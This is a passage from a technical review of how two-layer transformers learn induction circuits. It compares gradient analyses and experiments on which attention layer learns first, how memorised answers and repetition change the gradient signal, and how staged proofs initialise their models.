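The theorem assumes that $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the only trainable numbers and start at exactly zero, that all vectors are orthonormal, and that the query always concerns the last pair. It also assumes that training follows the population gradient in infinitely small steps.

Starting at zero is probably the least worrying of these. If $\gamma$ started slightly below zero, it would push $\beta$ the wrong way. But $\gamma$ would become positive within a time of order $N$, and $\beta$ would move by only about $1/N$ in the meantime.

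Orthonormal vectors remove all interference and require a dimension of at least $2N$. The task also needs only one copying strength, so the theorem does not cover how the times depend on vocabulary size or token frequencies, which mattered in Bietti and colleagues' experiments.

Placing the queried pair last reduces the gradient on $\beta$, because the last label's first-layer average covers the most tokens and so gives its item the least weight. If the query were equally likely to concern any of the ten pairs, the gradient on $\beta$ after the first move would be about 0.016 instead of 0.005. The ratio of these two gradients grows roughly like $\log N$, so with random queries the time $\beta$ takes to emerge should grow somewhat more slowly than $N^2$.

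Muşat and colleagues test different parts of the argument separately. They train the full model by stochastic gradient descent on 4, 8 and 16 pairs, with random queries and Gaussian vectors, and the weights take the predicted form apart from some noise. They also track all 19 numbers during training and find that the loss drops as $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ grow. An ordinary two-layer attention-only transformer, with separate query, key, value and output matrices and a cross-entropy loss, ends up with the same three patterns in its weights, though this isn't evidence about the order in which they form.

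The measured emergence times come from a narrower experiment, which trains only the three numbers, starting from zero, on orthonormal vectors, with the query always about the last pair. The times follow the predicted quadratic curve. This confirms the calculation under nearly the same assumptions as the proof, but does not test whether the time scales hold without those assumptions.

### Context length in language models

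It would be a mistake to read $\Theta(N^2)$ as a law for language models. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2 models on web text with context lengths from 4 to 2,048 tokens and batch sizes from 4 to 512 sequences. They dated the emergence of induction heads by the point at which attention to the token after an earlier occurrence began to rise. With $B$ for the batch size and $C$ for the context length, the number of training updates before that point was roughly proportional to

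$$B^{-0.37}\,C^{-0.62}.$$

Doubling the context length reduced the number of updates by about 35 percent but increased the number of tokens processed by about 30 percent. The theorem predicts that the time would quadruple. Induction heads did not form in contexts of 16 tokens or fewer.

The two results measure different things. In the item-label task, a longer context only adds distractors around a single prediction, while in web text it also adds predictions to learn from at each update and more repeated word pairs. Aoyama and colleagues attribute the earlier emergence to the number of tokens per update. When they separately varied the share of text chunks that contained repeated pairs, it changed how steeply the heads developed but had no significant effect on when they started. Their measure tracks only the finished attention pattern, so it doesn't show the order of the matrices.

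### Two gradient steps on Markov chains

A second analysis also updates both attention layers at every step, but it gives the model a working output from the start. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) generate each training sequence from a new Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next symbol depend only on the current one. Most of their chains have two or three symbols and random transition probabilities. To predict well, the model has to use the bigram strategy, which is to look up every earlier occurrence of the current symbol and count what followed it. The unigram strategy is cruder and counts how often each symbol occurs in the sequence, whatever came before it.

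Their transformers, with two attention-only layers and sequences of 100 symbols, went through both. The loss first fell quickly to the level of the unigram strategy, stayed near it for a long time, and then dropped again as the model switched to bigrams. To explain this, Edelman and colleagues analyze a linear model with two sets of parameters. At position $p$, it gives symbol $i$ the score

$$\sum_{t'\le p}\mathbb 1\{x_{t'}=i\}\sum_{u\le t'}v_{t'-u+1}\,W_k[x_p,x_u].$$

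The vector $v$ stands in for the first-layer attention matrix, with $v_1$ weighting the position itself, $v_2$ the one before it, and so on. The matrix $W_k$ stands in for the second-layer attention matrix and compares the current symbol with the symbols that $v$ picks out. Each position's total weight is added directly to the score for predicting the symbol there, so the model has no output matrix to learn. If only $v_2$ is nonzero and $W_k$ is the identity, the model counts bigrams. If only $v_1$ is nonzero and all the entries of $W_k$ are equal, it counts unigrams.

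The score is a product of $v$ and $W_k$, so neither would change if both started at zero. In the analysis, every entry of both therefore starts at the same positive constant $c$. Uniform softmax attention makes this unnecessary in Muşat and colleagues' model.

The calculation is for chains with two symbols. In the first gradient step, the diagonal entries of $W_k$ grow about four times as much as the off-diagonal ones (the leading coefficients are 0.045 and 0.011), so the second layer immediately begins to match each symbol with itself. The step on $v$ is much less useful. To leading order, $v_j$ grows in proportion to $(t-j+1)(t-j+2)$, where $t$ is the length of the sequence, so growth is largest for $v_1$ and declines smoothly as $j$ increases. In a sequence of length 100, $v_2$, the entry that the finished circuit needs, grows 2 percent less than $v_1$.

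The second step adds a new term to the gradient of $v$, which is proportional to the difference between the diagonal and off-diagonal entries of $W_k$. If the second layer has not begun to match symbols, this difference is zero and $v$ receives only the same uninformative gradient as before. If it has, the new term favors $v_2$ over $v_1$, with leading coefficients of 0.125 and 0.102, and $v_2$ becomes the largest entry when the sequence is long. (The published expression for the first coefficient has a sign error that would make it negative, but the expectation it stands for does equal 0.125.)

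The first layer's signal thus depends on what the second layer has learned, as in the three-step derivation of Bietti and colleagues. Here, however, both layers change at every step, and the training procedure does not impose the order. The result is limited to a linear model whose starting values favor no position. Edelman and colleagues say the evidence that the second layer learns first is less clear for full transformers.

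### A passing preference for odd offsets

The same calculation predicts that, as the first layer learns to attend one position back, it also comes to attend more to the positions three, five and seven back, although none of these helps in the final solution.

The reason is easiest to see in symmetric chains, in which both symbols have the same probability $a$ of repeating. Let $\lambda=2a-1$. The chain tends to repeat the current symbol when $\lambda$ is positive and to alternate when it is negative. For an offset of $m$ positions, the new term in the gradient of $v$ is proportional to the average of $\lambda^{m+1}$ over all chains. Repeating and alternating chains cancel out for even offsets, where the exponent is odd, and reinforce each other for odd offsets. In an alternating chain, the symbol three places back usually differs from the current one, just like the symbol one place back.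 If $a$ is uniformly random, the averages of $\lambda^{m+1}$ for offsets of 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 1/3, 0 and 1/5.

Edelman and colleagues also found this alternating pattern in real transformers, in the first layer's positional preferences shortly before the second drop in the loss. Because the theory predicts this spurious pattern in advance, the pattern is better evidence for the mechanism than the final circuit, which many other accounts of training would also predict.

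The averages also explain why their main proof, which shows that two gradient steps can reach the bigram solution, uses only symmetric chains with $a$ close to 1/2 in the second step. If $a$ lies within 0.1 of 1/2, the average for an offset of 3 is only 2.4 percent of the average for an offset of 1, compared with 60 percent when $a$ can be anything. These harder chains therefore isolate the previous position almost completely. The proof also uses weight decay to erase what the first step left behind. The proof is less clear about speed, because the main text says that the first step needs the larger learning rate, but the appendix assigns the larger one to the second step.

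### The delay from counting single symbols

The first gradient step on $v$ favors $v_1$, and $W_k$ starts uniform. This combination counts unigrams, so the model moves towards the unigram solution if $W_k$ learns slowly. Edelman and colleagues suspect that a similar mechanism causes the long plateau in transformers, although their linear model spends little or no time at the unigram solution.

They tested whether the unigram solution helps or hinders by changing the training data. They drew a number $x$ uniformly between 0 and 1 as the probability of the first symbol after one of the two symbols. For the probability of the first symbol after the other, they drew a number within 0.2 of

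$$\mu=x+q\,(1-2x)$$

and cut it off at 0 and 1. At $q=0$ the two probabilities are nearly equal, so the current symbol hardly matters and counting unigrams is close to optimal. At $q=1$ they nearly mirror each other. Both symbols are then about equally common in the long run, and counting unigrams is hardly better than guessing. The researchers trained transformers on data between these extremes and evaluated all of them on the original distribution.

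Transformers trained on data with little or no unigram signal learned much faster and had no long plateau, even though they were evaluated on chains where unigrams do help. The linear model is consistent with this result. For exactly symmetric chains, the first gradient step no longer favors $v_1$ but lowers it slightly more than the other entries, while in $W_k$ only the diagonal grows. The leading coefficient of that growth is infinite because of chains that almost never change symbol, so the calculation supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

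Changing $q$ also changes how much there is to learn from bigrams, so the experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the unigram solution. Near $q=0$ the current symbol is almost uninformative, and an induction circuit would improve predictions very little. Near $q=1$ the current symbol is often highly informative, and the gradient for matching symbols is cleaner. Some of the speed-up may therefore come from a stronger signal for the induction circuit rather than from the absence of the unigram shortcut.

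## How memorised answers and repetition in the data change the signal

The gradient of every matrix in the circuit depends on the model's prediction error, so anything else in the network that lowers that error weakens the circuit's signal. The early learning of global bigrams and the delay from counting unigrams already suggested this. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) describes a similar transition, in which a two-layer transformer switches abruptly from an n-gram solution to an induction head.

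In the proof for joint training, answers could not be memorised because the items and labels changed with every sequence. Muşat and colleagues left the trade-off to future work. In their 2026 paper, they add memorised answers and calculate how much these weaken the signal.

### A fourth coordinate

The 2026 paper covers a class of block-list tasks, in which the context is a list of short blocks of tokens and the model must continue the last one. Blocks of two give the item-label task, longer blocks give in-context n-grams, and chained pairs give k-hop induction. Each block has a random positional offset, as if irrelevant text separated the blocks, so position is useful only within a block. Common tokens form fixed pairs that the model can memorise, just as "Turing" often follows "Alan". Rare tokens get new random embeddings in every sequence, so the model has to copy their successors from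 the context.

Symmetry again confines the population gradient to a few dimensions. Exchanging whole pairs of common tokens leaves the data unchanged, so a matrix can learn only to link a token to itself or to its partner. In blocks of two, it can link a position only to itself or to the one before. This gives the first-layer attention matrix four coordinates. The second-layer attention matrix has 16, because its queries and keys can each use either the original embeddings or the first head's output. The output matrix has eight, which brings the total to 28. Weights that start in this subspace stay there, but only experiments support the claim that other weights move towards it.

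Three of the coordinates are $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, as before. The fourth, $\delta$, maps the current token directly to its usual partner without using either attention head. Like $\gamma$, it belongs to the output matrix.

Musat and colleagues trained a small model on four pairs and a query, with merged key-query matrices and fixed value projections. Only these four coordinates grew appreciably in 250 steps. $\delta$ levelled off well before the others had moved much, although 90 percent of the tokens were rare. In a second run, they removed everything except the four coordinates after every step, and the model learned at much the same pace. Ablations of the first model confirmed what each part does:

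| Coordinates kept | Accuracy on rare pairs | Accuracy on memorised pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 77% | 22% |
| $\alpha,\beta,\gamma$ | 75% | 10% |
| $\delta$ | 1% | 99% |
| Any two of $\alpha,\beta,\gamma$ | at most 5% | at most 6% |

(The test of memorised pairs leaves the answer out of the context, where an active induction head copies a wrong token.)

### How much a memorised answer takes away

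Let $f_r$ be the probability that a token is rare, and $f_v$ the probability that a common token's successor differs from its usual partner. Once the model has learned $\delta$, the circuit's gradient depends on the kind of query:

| Query | Share of the data | Circuit's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Rare token | $f_r$ | unchanged |
| Common token, usual partner | $(1-f_r)(1-f_v)$ | close to zero |
| Common token, different partner | $(1-f_r)f_v$ | almost unchanged |

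Adding the rows gives Theorem 2 of the paper, where $\nabla_{\rm circuit}L$ is the derivative of the loss along the direction of the whole circuit and $|\mathcal V|$ is the size of the vocabulary:

$$\mathbb E\big[\nabla_{\rm circuit}L\big]_{\text{with }\delta}=\big(f_r+(1-f_r)f_v\big)\,\mathbb E\big[\nabla_{\rm circuit}L\big]_{\text{without }\delta}+O\big(|\mathcal V|e^{-\delta}+|\mathcal V|^{-1}\big).$$

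The push towards the right token is proportional to one minus its probability. With a large vocabulary, this is close to 1 both when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and when it puts most of it on a wrong memorised token, as in the last row of the table.

With $f_r=f_v=0.1$, the factor is $0.1+0.9\times0.1=0.19$, so the circuit loses about four fifths of its gradient. The training run described above had $f_r=0.9$ and $f_v=0$, which gives a factor of 0.9, a loss of only a tenth. Memorisation came first in that run, but the run is a weak test of the suppression.

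The theorem's limit of infinite $\delta$ is also hard to reach when $f_v$ is above zero. Until the circuit works, the model minimises its loss on common tokens by giving the usual partner a probability of $1-f_v$, or 0.9 in the example. Queries whose correct answer is the usual partner then keep a tenth of their gradient, which raises the factor from 0.19 to about 0.27.

A second assumption is that the memorised partner doesn't appear elsewhere in the context by chance. Musat and colleagues note that their own sampler violates this assumption, which adds an error of order $n(1-f_r)/|\mathcal V^c|$ for $n$ blocks and $|\mathcal V^c|$ common tokens. For four blocks, 16 common tokens and $f_r=0.1$, this error term is about 0.23, larger than the factor of 0.19. The exact factor is therefore reliable only for large vocabularies.

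### A delay without a reordering

The circuit's gradient in Theorem 2 is a single number that sums contributions from all three matrices. But the argument also works for $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ separately. $\delta$ affects their gradients only through the predicted probabilities, so all three gradients shrink by the same factor.

Under plain gradient descent with small steps, a common factor changes the speed of learning but not its path. At 0.19 of the normal speed, each early threshold takes about 5.3 times as long to reach, and the order of the three coordinates stays the same. This assumes that $\delta$ has already settled and that the circuit's own scores are still moderate. An optimiser such as Adam would undo part of the delay, because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradient.

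Musat and colleagues plot all 28 coordinates during training in their appendix, but they report no emergence times for $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The argument for the order of these three still depends on the earlier proof.

The effect on gradient norms is different because $\gamma$ and $\delta$ share a matrix. With $f_r=f_v=0.1$, a context of nine tokens and all weights at zero, and ignoring terms of order $1/|\mathcal V|$, the gradient on $\delta$ is about 0.81, the share of queries that memory can answer. The gradient on $\gamma$ is about 0.11, because the answer makes up a ninth of the averaged context. The output matrix would therefore have a large gradient at the start of training, as the top-down order seems to require, but most of it would come from memorisation.

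### Repetition within a context

Repeating the relevant pair has the opposite effect. If it occurs $b$ times among $n$ blocks, Theorem 3 says that the circuit's gradient is

$$b\,\big(1+O(b/n)\big)$$

times its size for a single occurrence. The proof splits the gradient into contributions from each block. Unrelated blocks cancel on average, while every copy of the relevant pair contributes equally. For each of the three matrices, a copy's contribution contains exactly one factor of the second-layer attention on its label, so $b$ copies multiply all three gradients by about $b$. In a long context, four copies would raise the factor of 0.19 to 0.76. The order again stays the same.

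A simpler model makes the effect on training time explicit. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, trained one attention layer to find a single relevant token among $T$ and apply a fixed linear map to it. Let $w$ be the strength of the learned map, $a$ the advantage of the relevant token's attention score, and $d$ the dimension. Near the start,

$$\dot w\approx\frac{1+a}{\sqrt d\,T},\qquad \dot a\approx\frac{w}{\sqrt d\,T}.$$

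As in the induction circuit, attention can't learn until the output weights have begun to. If the relevant token occurs $B$ times, both learn faster, and the length of the plateau is proportional to $1/B$. In a two-layer transformer trained with Adam, the measured length scaled as $B^{-0.8}$, so doubling $B$ shortened the plateau by about 43 percent rather than by half.

The evidence for an earlier start is weaker in natural text. Aoyama and colleagues found that the share of text chunks with repeated word pairs had no significant effect on when the heads formed, although no heads formed when the share was only 30 percent. This tests Theorem 3 only indirectly, because the researchers varied how many chunks contained a repeat, not how often a pair recurred within a chunk.

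### Memorised answers that help attention

Repetition across sequences can speed up attention even though it encourages memorisation. In another experiment, Zucchet and colleagues replaced the relevant token with one particular token in a fraction $p$ of the sequences. The output weights learned the answer for that token first. This gave the attention scores a useful signal sooner, and better attention then sped up learning for all the other tokens. The plateau's length was roughly proportional to

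$$\frac{\sqrt d\,T}{\sqrt{p^2d+(1-p)^2}},$$

which for $d=64$ and $p=0.5$ is a quarter of its length without repetition. The benefit was temporary, since the uneven data slowed learning later on.

The two results are compatible because the memorised answers reach the output by different routes. $\delta$ bypasses attention and removes the error that attention would have learned from. The repeated token reaches the output only through attention, so once its answer is learned, improving attention reduces the loss more.

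Singh and colleagues found in their 2025 experiments that a label-recalling strategy both helped and hindered induction. This strategy used the same second-layer heads as induction and later replaced it. Induction could not emerge quickly unless the strategy was slowly developing, but it did not emerge if the strategy was already fully formed.

### Data that change the signal for one matrix

A factor common to all the matrices cannot change the order in which they receive gradient signal, but some properties of the data affect only one matrix. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained models on sequences from random ten-state Markov chains. They analyzed a reduced transformer whose output weights already work at the start of training. In this transformer, $\alpha$ denotes first-layer attention to the previous state and $\beta$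 denotes second-layer matching.

Averaged over these chains, the next state is slightly more likely than chance to be the state just before the current one. The first layer can use this correlation through a direct path to the output, so $\alpha$ receives a gradient signal before $\beta$ has grown. Both initially grow in proportion to time $t$, but $\beta$ grows faster. Gibson and colleagues then removed the correlation by redrawing the second-to-last state of each sequence. $\beta$ still grew in proportion to $t$, but $\alpha$ now grew as $t^2$, as expected if its gradient is proportional to $\beta$, so that $\alpha$ depends on $\beta$ growing first.

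Whether the circuit forms depends on $K$, the number of different chains in the training data. Below about 94 chains, the full transformer memorised them, and above that it developed an induction circuit. Near the threshold, runs that differed only in their random seed either formed the circuit early or had not formed it after 50,000 steps. Gibson and colleagues explain this with a gate that divides the prediction between memorisation and the induction circuit. The gate gives more weight to whichever is currently better and scales down the other's gradient. Under Theorem 2, the circuit keeps a fixed fraction of its gradient, but with this gate the weaker solution's fraction can keep shrinking.

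To test this, they weakened only the gradient on first-layer attention to the previous state, which roughly doubled the threshold without any change to the architecture. Slower learning in one matrix can thus lead the model to memorise answers instead of forming the induction circuit.

Competition can also take place within a single matrix, as between the induction pattern and the positional links in the model of Kawata and colleagues. If $q_\ell$ is the probability of having $\ell$ irrelevant tokens before each trigger, their relative strength depends on

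$$R=\frac{\max_\ell q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

The matrix learns the induction pattern rather than the competing one when $R$ is below a threshold of order $1/N_{\mathrm{trg}}$, where $N_{\mathrm{trg}}$ is the number of possible triggers. A single fixed distance gives $R=1$, while equally likely distances from 3 to 8 give about 0.27. A three-layer transformer with all weights trained together showed the same trend, though less sharply. Because both patterns are in the same matrix, we can't tell from its gradient norm which one it is learning.

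### Which layers form the circuit

With three layers, even the identity of the "first-layer" matrix is open. Musat and colleagues trained a model with one head per layer on rare tokens only, so that memorisation could not help. Three induction circuits were possible:

| Previous-token head | Induction head | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| layer 1 | layer 2 | $\alpha,\beta,\gamma$ |
| layer 1 | layer 3 | $\alpha,\beta',\gamma'$ |
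| layer 2 | layer 3 | $\alpha',\beta'',\gamma'$ |

They trained only these seven coordinates, starting $\beta$ and $\beta''$ at random values between 0 and 0.6 and the rest at zero. Over several thousand runs, the starting values largely determined which circuit won. A large $\beta''$ favoured the circuit in layers 2 and 3, as expected, but a large $\beta$ helped the circuit in layers 1 and 3, even though that circuit doesn't contain $\beta$. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need both to be large.

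This is probably because the two circuits starting in layer 1 share $\alpha$. A large $\beta$ can strengthen $\alpha$, which the induction head in layer 3 also uses. Musat and colleagues suggest that $\beta''$ acts less directly, by strengthening the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which inhibits the one in layers 1 and 3 and allows the one in layers 1 and 2 to form.

The layer-2 attention matrix's place in the top-down order therefore depends on which circuit the model has formed. If the matrix does the matching, it should learn before layer 1, and if it attends to the previous token, it should learn after layer 3. Anyone comparing gradients layer by layer has to identify the circuit first.

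## Setups in which the first attention layer learns earlier

In several proofs, researchers train the first attention layer before the second and still get a working induction circuit. In each case, the later part of the circuit already works a little when training starts, and the researchers choose which weights to train in each stage, so these results don't necessarily contradict the top-down order.

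### Four staged analyses

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, use sequences in which each token depends on at most one earlier token, its parent. The positions of the parents are the same in every sequence, but the transition probabilities differ between sequences. If every token's parent is the one directly before it, the sequences are Markov chains, and the bigram strategy predicts best. Nichani and colleagues train two matrices in separate stages, first $W_K^1$, which compares positions, and then $W_K^2$, which compares tokens. They fix the output side so that the model returns the average of the tokens that the second layer attends to.

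In *Unveiling Induction Heads*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) extend this to chains in which a token can depend on several earlier ones. Their first attention layer has several heads, each with one trainable weight per distance between tokens. A feed-forward layer then selects which heads' outputs to combine, and the second attention layer has a single trainable number $a$ that multiplies all its attention scores. They train the feed-forward layer first, then the first attention layer, then $a$.

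*How Transformers Implement Induction Heads* (Wang et al., 2024; later renamed *How Transformers Get Rich*) uses a target with two components. One is always the token two places before the last, which the paper calls a 4-gram because it depends only on the last three tokens. The other is the output of an induction head. The first layer has one trainable parameter, which controls how steeply attention falls with distance, and the second layer has five. The first layer finishes learning before the second layer starts.

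*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) mainly proves that two layers with one head each can represent induction over any number of preceding tokens. Its gradient analysis covers only chains in which each token depends on one preceding token. The analysis trains the first layer's positional weights, then a single attention strength in the second layer.

| Analysis | Order of training | In place at the start |
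|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues | $W_K^1$, then $W_K^2$ | copying to the output; $W_K^2$ as a small multiple of the identity |
| Chen, Sheen and colleagues | feed-forward layer, first-layer positional weights, second-layer strength $a$ | copying to the output; a preferred distance for each first-layer head; a small positive $a$ |
| Wang, E and colleagues | first-layer positional parameter, then the second layer | a small positive value for every parameter |
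| *What One Cannot, Two Can* | first-layer positional weights, then second-layer strength | copying to the output; a feed-forward layer that supplies the right query |

All four prove that their training procedure works, but none proves that joint training would follow the same order.

### How a small starting value supplies the signal

In the top-down derivation, $W_K^1$ has no gradient until $W_K^2$ has learned something. Nichani and colleagues avoid this by initializing $W_K^2$ to $\beta_0$ times the identity matrix, with a small positive $\beta_0$. The second layer then attends slightly more to positions where the first layer has copied the current token. This extra attention reduces the loss more when the first layer copies from the right position, so the loss depends on $W_K^1$ from the first step.

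Let $N$ be the number of different tokens, $T$ the length of the sequence, and $a_{ij}$ the first-layer attention from position $i$ to position $j$. Up to an error that shrinks as sequences get longer, their Lemma 3 says that

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_K^1(i,j)}\approx\frac{\beta_0}{NT}\,a_{ij}\,(g_{ij}-\bar g_i),\qquad g_{ij}=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{s,s'}\frac{\pi(s'\mid s)}{\mu_\pi(s')}\,\mathbb P(z_j=s,\,z_i=s')\Big]-1 .$$

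Here $\pi(s'\mid s)$ is the probability that $s'$ follows $s$, $\mu_\pi(s')$ is the overall frequency of $s'$, and $\bar g_i$ is the average of $g_{ij}$ under the current attention. $g_{ij}$ is large if the tokens at $j$ and $i$ often look like a transition of the chain. For the parent of $i$, it equals the $\chi^2$ mutual information between the two tokens, which measures how strongly they depend on each other. Every other position has a smaller value, because each further step along the chain loses information. The gradient therefore favors the parent from the first step until the head attends to almost nothing else.

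For symmetric chains with two symbols, $g_{ij}$ at a distance of $m$ positions is the average of $\lambda^{m+1}$, where $\lambda$ is again the probability of repeating a symbol minus the probability of switching. Edelman and colleagues found the same quantity in the second gradient step of their linear model, after the second layer had begun to match symbols. Here it appears in the first step because the initial $W_K^2$ already matches symbols to some extent.

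The first layer's gradient is proportional to $\beta_0$, so at $\beta_0=0$ the layer would not learn, and a small negative $\beta_0$ would push its attention away from the parent. The size of $\beta_0$ also affects which layer learns first, because the gradient of $W_K^2$ doesn't contain this factor. An untrained first layer already leaves faint markers that $W_K^2$ can learn to match. In Muşat and colleagues' equations for joint training, the first layer's strength grows at less than $\beta$ times the rate of the second layer's, so at $\beta=0.01$ the second layer's grows more than 100 times as fast. Something similar should hold here, so if both matrices had trained together from a small $\beta_0$, the second layer would probably have learned first.

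After the first stage, $W_K^2$ grows to a strength of order $\log T$, which is required for a softmax to concentrate on the matching positions among $T$. The final loss approaches the best possible value as sequences get longer. The proof requires $T$ to be much larger than $N$, whereas the bounds of Bietti and colleagues require the reverse.

Nichani and colleagues also trained all the weights of two-layer, attention-only transformers, in which each layer appends its output to the residual stream. The trained weights had the form that the proof assumes, which supports their choice of which weights to keep in the simplified model. Because this result concerns only the end of training, it is not evidence about the order in which the weights were learned.

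### A first layer that starts almost finished

The proof by Chen, Sheen and colleagues makes a stronger assumption about initialization, that head $h$ already prefers the token $h$ places back. With three heads and a window of three tokens, their condition implies that each head starts with nearly 99 percent of its attention on that token. Their simulation uses a weaker preference, but each head still starts at 91 percent. The stage that trains the first layer therefore sharpens a pattern that is already mostly present.

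This preference is also why the feed-forward layer can learn before either attention layer. The feed-forward layer selects which preceding tokens the second attention layer matches on. If all the heads attended uniformly, they would all output the same average, and sets of distances of the same size would be indistinguishable to the feed-forward layer. Because the heads are already close to their trained attention patterns, each set has its own gradient. The feed-forward layer learns to select the set that maximises a modified mutual information, which is higher if the set predicts the next token well and lower if its combinations of tokens rarely recur.

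The three stages run at very different rates. The feed-forward layer's preference for the winning set grows exponentially, the first layer's attention converges polynomially, and $a$ grows slowly towards the end. Chen, Sheen and colleagues argue that because the rates differ so much, the same stages should appear when all the weights train together.

That conclusion seems too strong. Growth in the first two stages is proportional to $a$, which the proof keeps fixed at a starting value of order $T^{-3/2}$ or less. The gradient of $a$ is not proportional to $a$. By the paper's approximations, it starts as a weighted average of the information scores of the different sets. In joint training, $a$ could therefore reach an ordinary size long before the feed-forward layer would have finished at the pace it has when $a$ is fixed.

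The starting scale of the feed-forward layer also matters, because the layer's relative growth rate is proportional to $a/C$, where $C$ is the sum of its squared coefficients. In the simulation, seven coefficients start at 0.01, so $C$ is 0.0007 and the layer learns very fast. Larger starting coefficients would slow it down without changing what the network initially computes.

One experiment in the paper did not use stages and also trained query, key and value matrices in the first layer. The correct set of distances was one and two places back. The feed-forward layer first favored two and three places back, and the loss fell sharply only when the correct set began to take over. The weight on the correct set reached about 0.6, compared with almost 1 in staged training. The run confirms that joint training can find the solution, but it does not establish which attention layer learned first,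 because the paper shows the first layer's positional weights only before and after the run.

### From n-grams to induction within the second layer

Wang, E, and colleagues prove that their first-layer parameter grows without limit in the first stage, so the head ends up attending only to the previous token. The starting values of the second layer make this possible, because the gradient would be zero if all the parameters started at zero.

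The first layer may not learn from the induction task at all. In the paper's formula for the model, only the head for the 4-gram component takes the first layer's output as input. The formula for the induction head already contains the correct previous token. Taken literally, the model's formula implies that all of the first layer's signal comes from the 4-gram component.

The second stage produces the paper's main result, a delayed switch from the 4-gram to induction. The 4-gram's share of the loss falls by 99 percent within a time that does not depend on sequence length, while at least 99 percent of the induction component's loss remains. Learning induction then takes a time of order

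$$\frac{(1+r)^2\,T\,\log(1/\sigma)}{w_*^2},$$

where $r$ is the weight of the 4-gram relative to the induction component, $\sigma$ is the common starting value, and $w_*$ determines how sharply the target induction head attends. With the simulation's values of $r=1$, $T=1000$, $\sigma=0.01$ and $w_*=0.49$, this comes to about 77,000 units of time, before constants.

The first layer is frozen in its finished form throughout the second stage, so the second-layer weights learn both the 4-gram and the induction component. This delay is therefore not evidence that the first layer learns early and the second late.

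Within the induction head, the order even looks top-down. While its attention is nearly uniform, the head averages about $T$ independent numbers, so its output has variance $1/T$. The weight that scales this output therefore settles in a time of order $T$. The weight that controls matching grows exponentially from $\sigma$, at a rate of order $w_*^2/((1+r)^2T)$. With the simulation's values, the matching weight would take about 77 times as long, again ignoring constant factors.

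### A rule for early learning

In these cases, as in the top-down order, a matrix gets an early gradient signal if the rest of its path, from the input to the matrix and from the matrix to the output, already carries useful information. That information can come from earlier training, the starting values, or the design of the model.

When all weights start at zero, uniform attention lets the gradient signal reach only the output matrix. Nichani and colleagues instead fix the output matrix and start $W_K^2$ at a small nonzero value, which lets the signal reach $W_K^1$. Chen, Sheen and colleagues preset the distances at which the heads attend, which gives the feed-forward layer the input it needs to receive a signal.

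*What One Cannot, Two Can* fits the rule too. Its second layer attends to position $i$ in proportion to $\exp(a_2\,v_i^\top u_T)$, where $v_i$ is the first layer's output at that position, $u_T$ represents the current token and $a_2$ is the trainable strength. If $a_2$ were zero, attention would be uniform whatever $v_i$ contained and the first layer would receive no gradient, so the first stage can work only if $a_2$ starts at a nonzero value. The analysis also assumes that the feed-forward layer outputs the correct $u_T$ while the first layer is still poor. This is reasonable for chains in which only one preceding token matters, because $u_T$ is then just the current token, which a skip connection can deliver. The proof omits layer normalisation in the first stage and restores it in the second, but ordinary training would not make this change halfway through.

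These agreements are weak evidence for the rule, which is close to a restatement of the chain rule of calculus. A staged proof could hardly contradict it, because the researchers had to choose starting values that made the first stage work. The rule also predicts only when a matrix receives a gradient signal, not whether it finishes learning early, which depends on the signal's strength and on what else is changing at the time. A better test would be to train both layers together, remove one route to the output, and check whether the order of growth changes as predicted.

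### When attending to the previous token pays off by itself

Gibson and colleagues came closest to such a test. When they removed a short-range correlation from their Markov chains, the first layer's early growth slowed from linear to quadratic. Their theory also gives how fast the two layers learn relative to each other. Most of the first layer's early signal comes through its direct path to the output, which has no role in the finished induction circuit.

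Before induction forms, three paths share the output about equally. The first-layer strength $\alpha$ and the second-layer strength $\beta$ then grow at approximately

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}\approx\frac{F}{3T},\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx\frac{I\,H_T}{3T},\qquad H_T=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1T .$$

The number $F$ measures how much more likely than chance a chain is to return to its state from two steps earlier, and is about 0.08 for the ten-state chains. The number $I$ measures how strongly the current state predicts the next one, and is also about 0.08 if all the states are roughly equally common. The second layer therefore learns faster by a factor of about $H_T$, or 6 for a sequence of 256 states. It is faster because it adds up weak signals over the whole sequence, whereas the direct path gains only from the state just before the last.

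By these equations, the first layer would learn earlier if $F$ were larger than $I\,H_T$. This cannot easily happen in a Markov chain, where the next state depends only on the current one, and the correlation with the previous state is a small side effect.

In text, the previous token helps a great deal in predicting the next one. Many words can follow "order", but after "in order" the next word is very likely to be "to". A first-layer head that attends to the previous token can add "in" to the residual stream at the position of "order", and the output layer can use it without second-layer attention. Wang, E and colleagues give a similar reason for choosing a 4-gram as their competing target. The first layer already makes the last two tokens available, so before a two-layer transformer learns induction, it must learn simpler targets that depend only on those tokens.

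Previous-token heads offer no such benefit in the tasks behind the top-down proofs. In Bietti and colleagues' data, the current token is enough to predict an ordinary character, and Muşat and colleagues' random items and labels have no short-range patterns to learn. A language model could therefore develop previous-token heads early, for short-range prediction, without contradicting either analysis. $W_K^2$ would later learn from clear markers instead of the faint ones that uniform attention leaves.

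### Previous-token attention without an induction head

First-layer attention to the previous state can be useful without an induction head, as in the full transformer of Gibson and colleagues. When this model memorised its training chains, it identified which chain a sequence came from, at first by the frequencies of single states. Later it used pairs of neighbouring states, and the first layer came to attend to the previous state. The second layer continued to spread its attention over the sequence and never developed the matching pattern of an induction head.

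In this circuit, the first feed-forward layer turns each pair of states into a code, the second attention layer averages the codes, and the second feed-forward layer uses the average to retrieve the right probabilities. The code has to be nonlinear, since the average of a linear code would depend only on how often each state occurred. The first attention layer's gradient signal must therefore come through the feed-forward layers. A rise in previous-token attention alone is ambiguous evidence that an induction circuit is forming.

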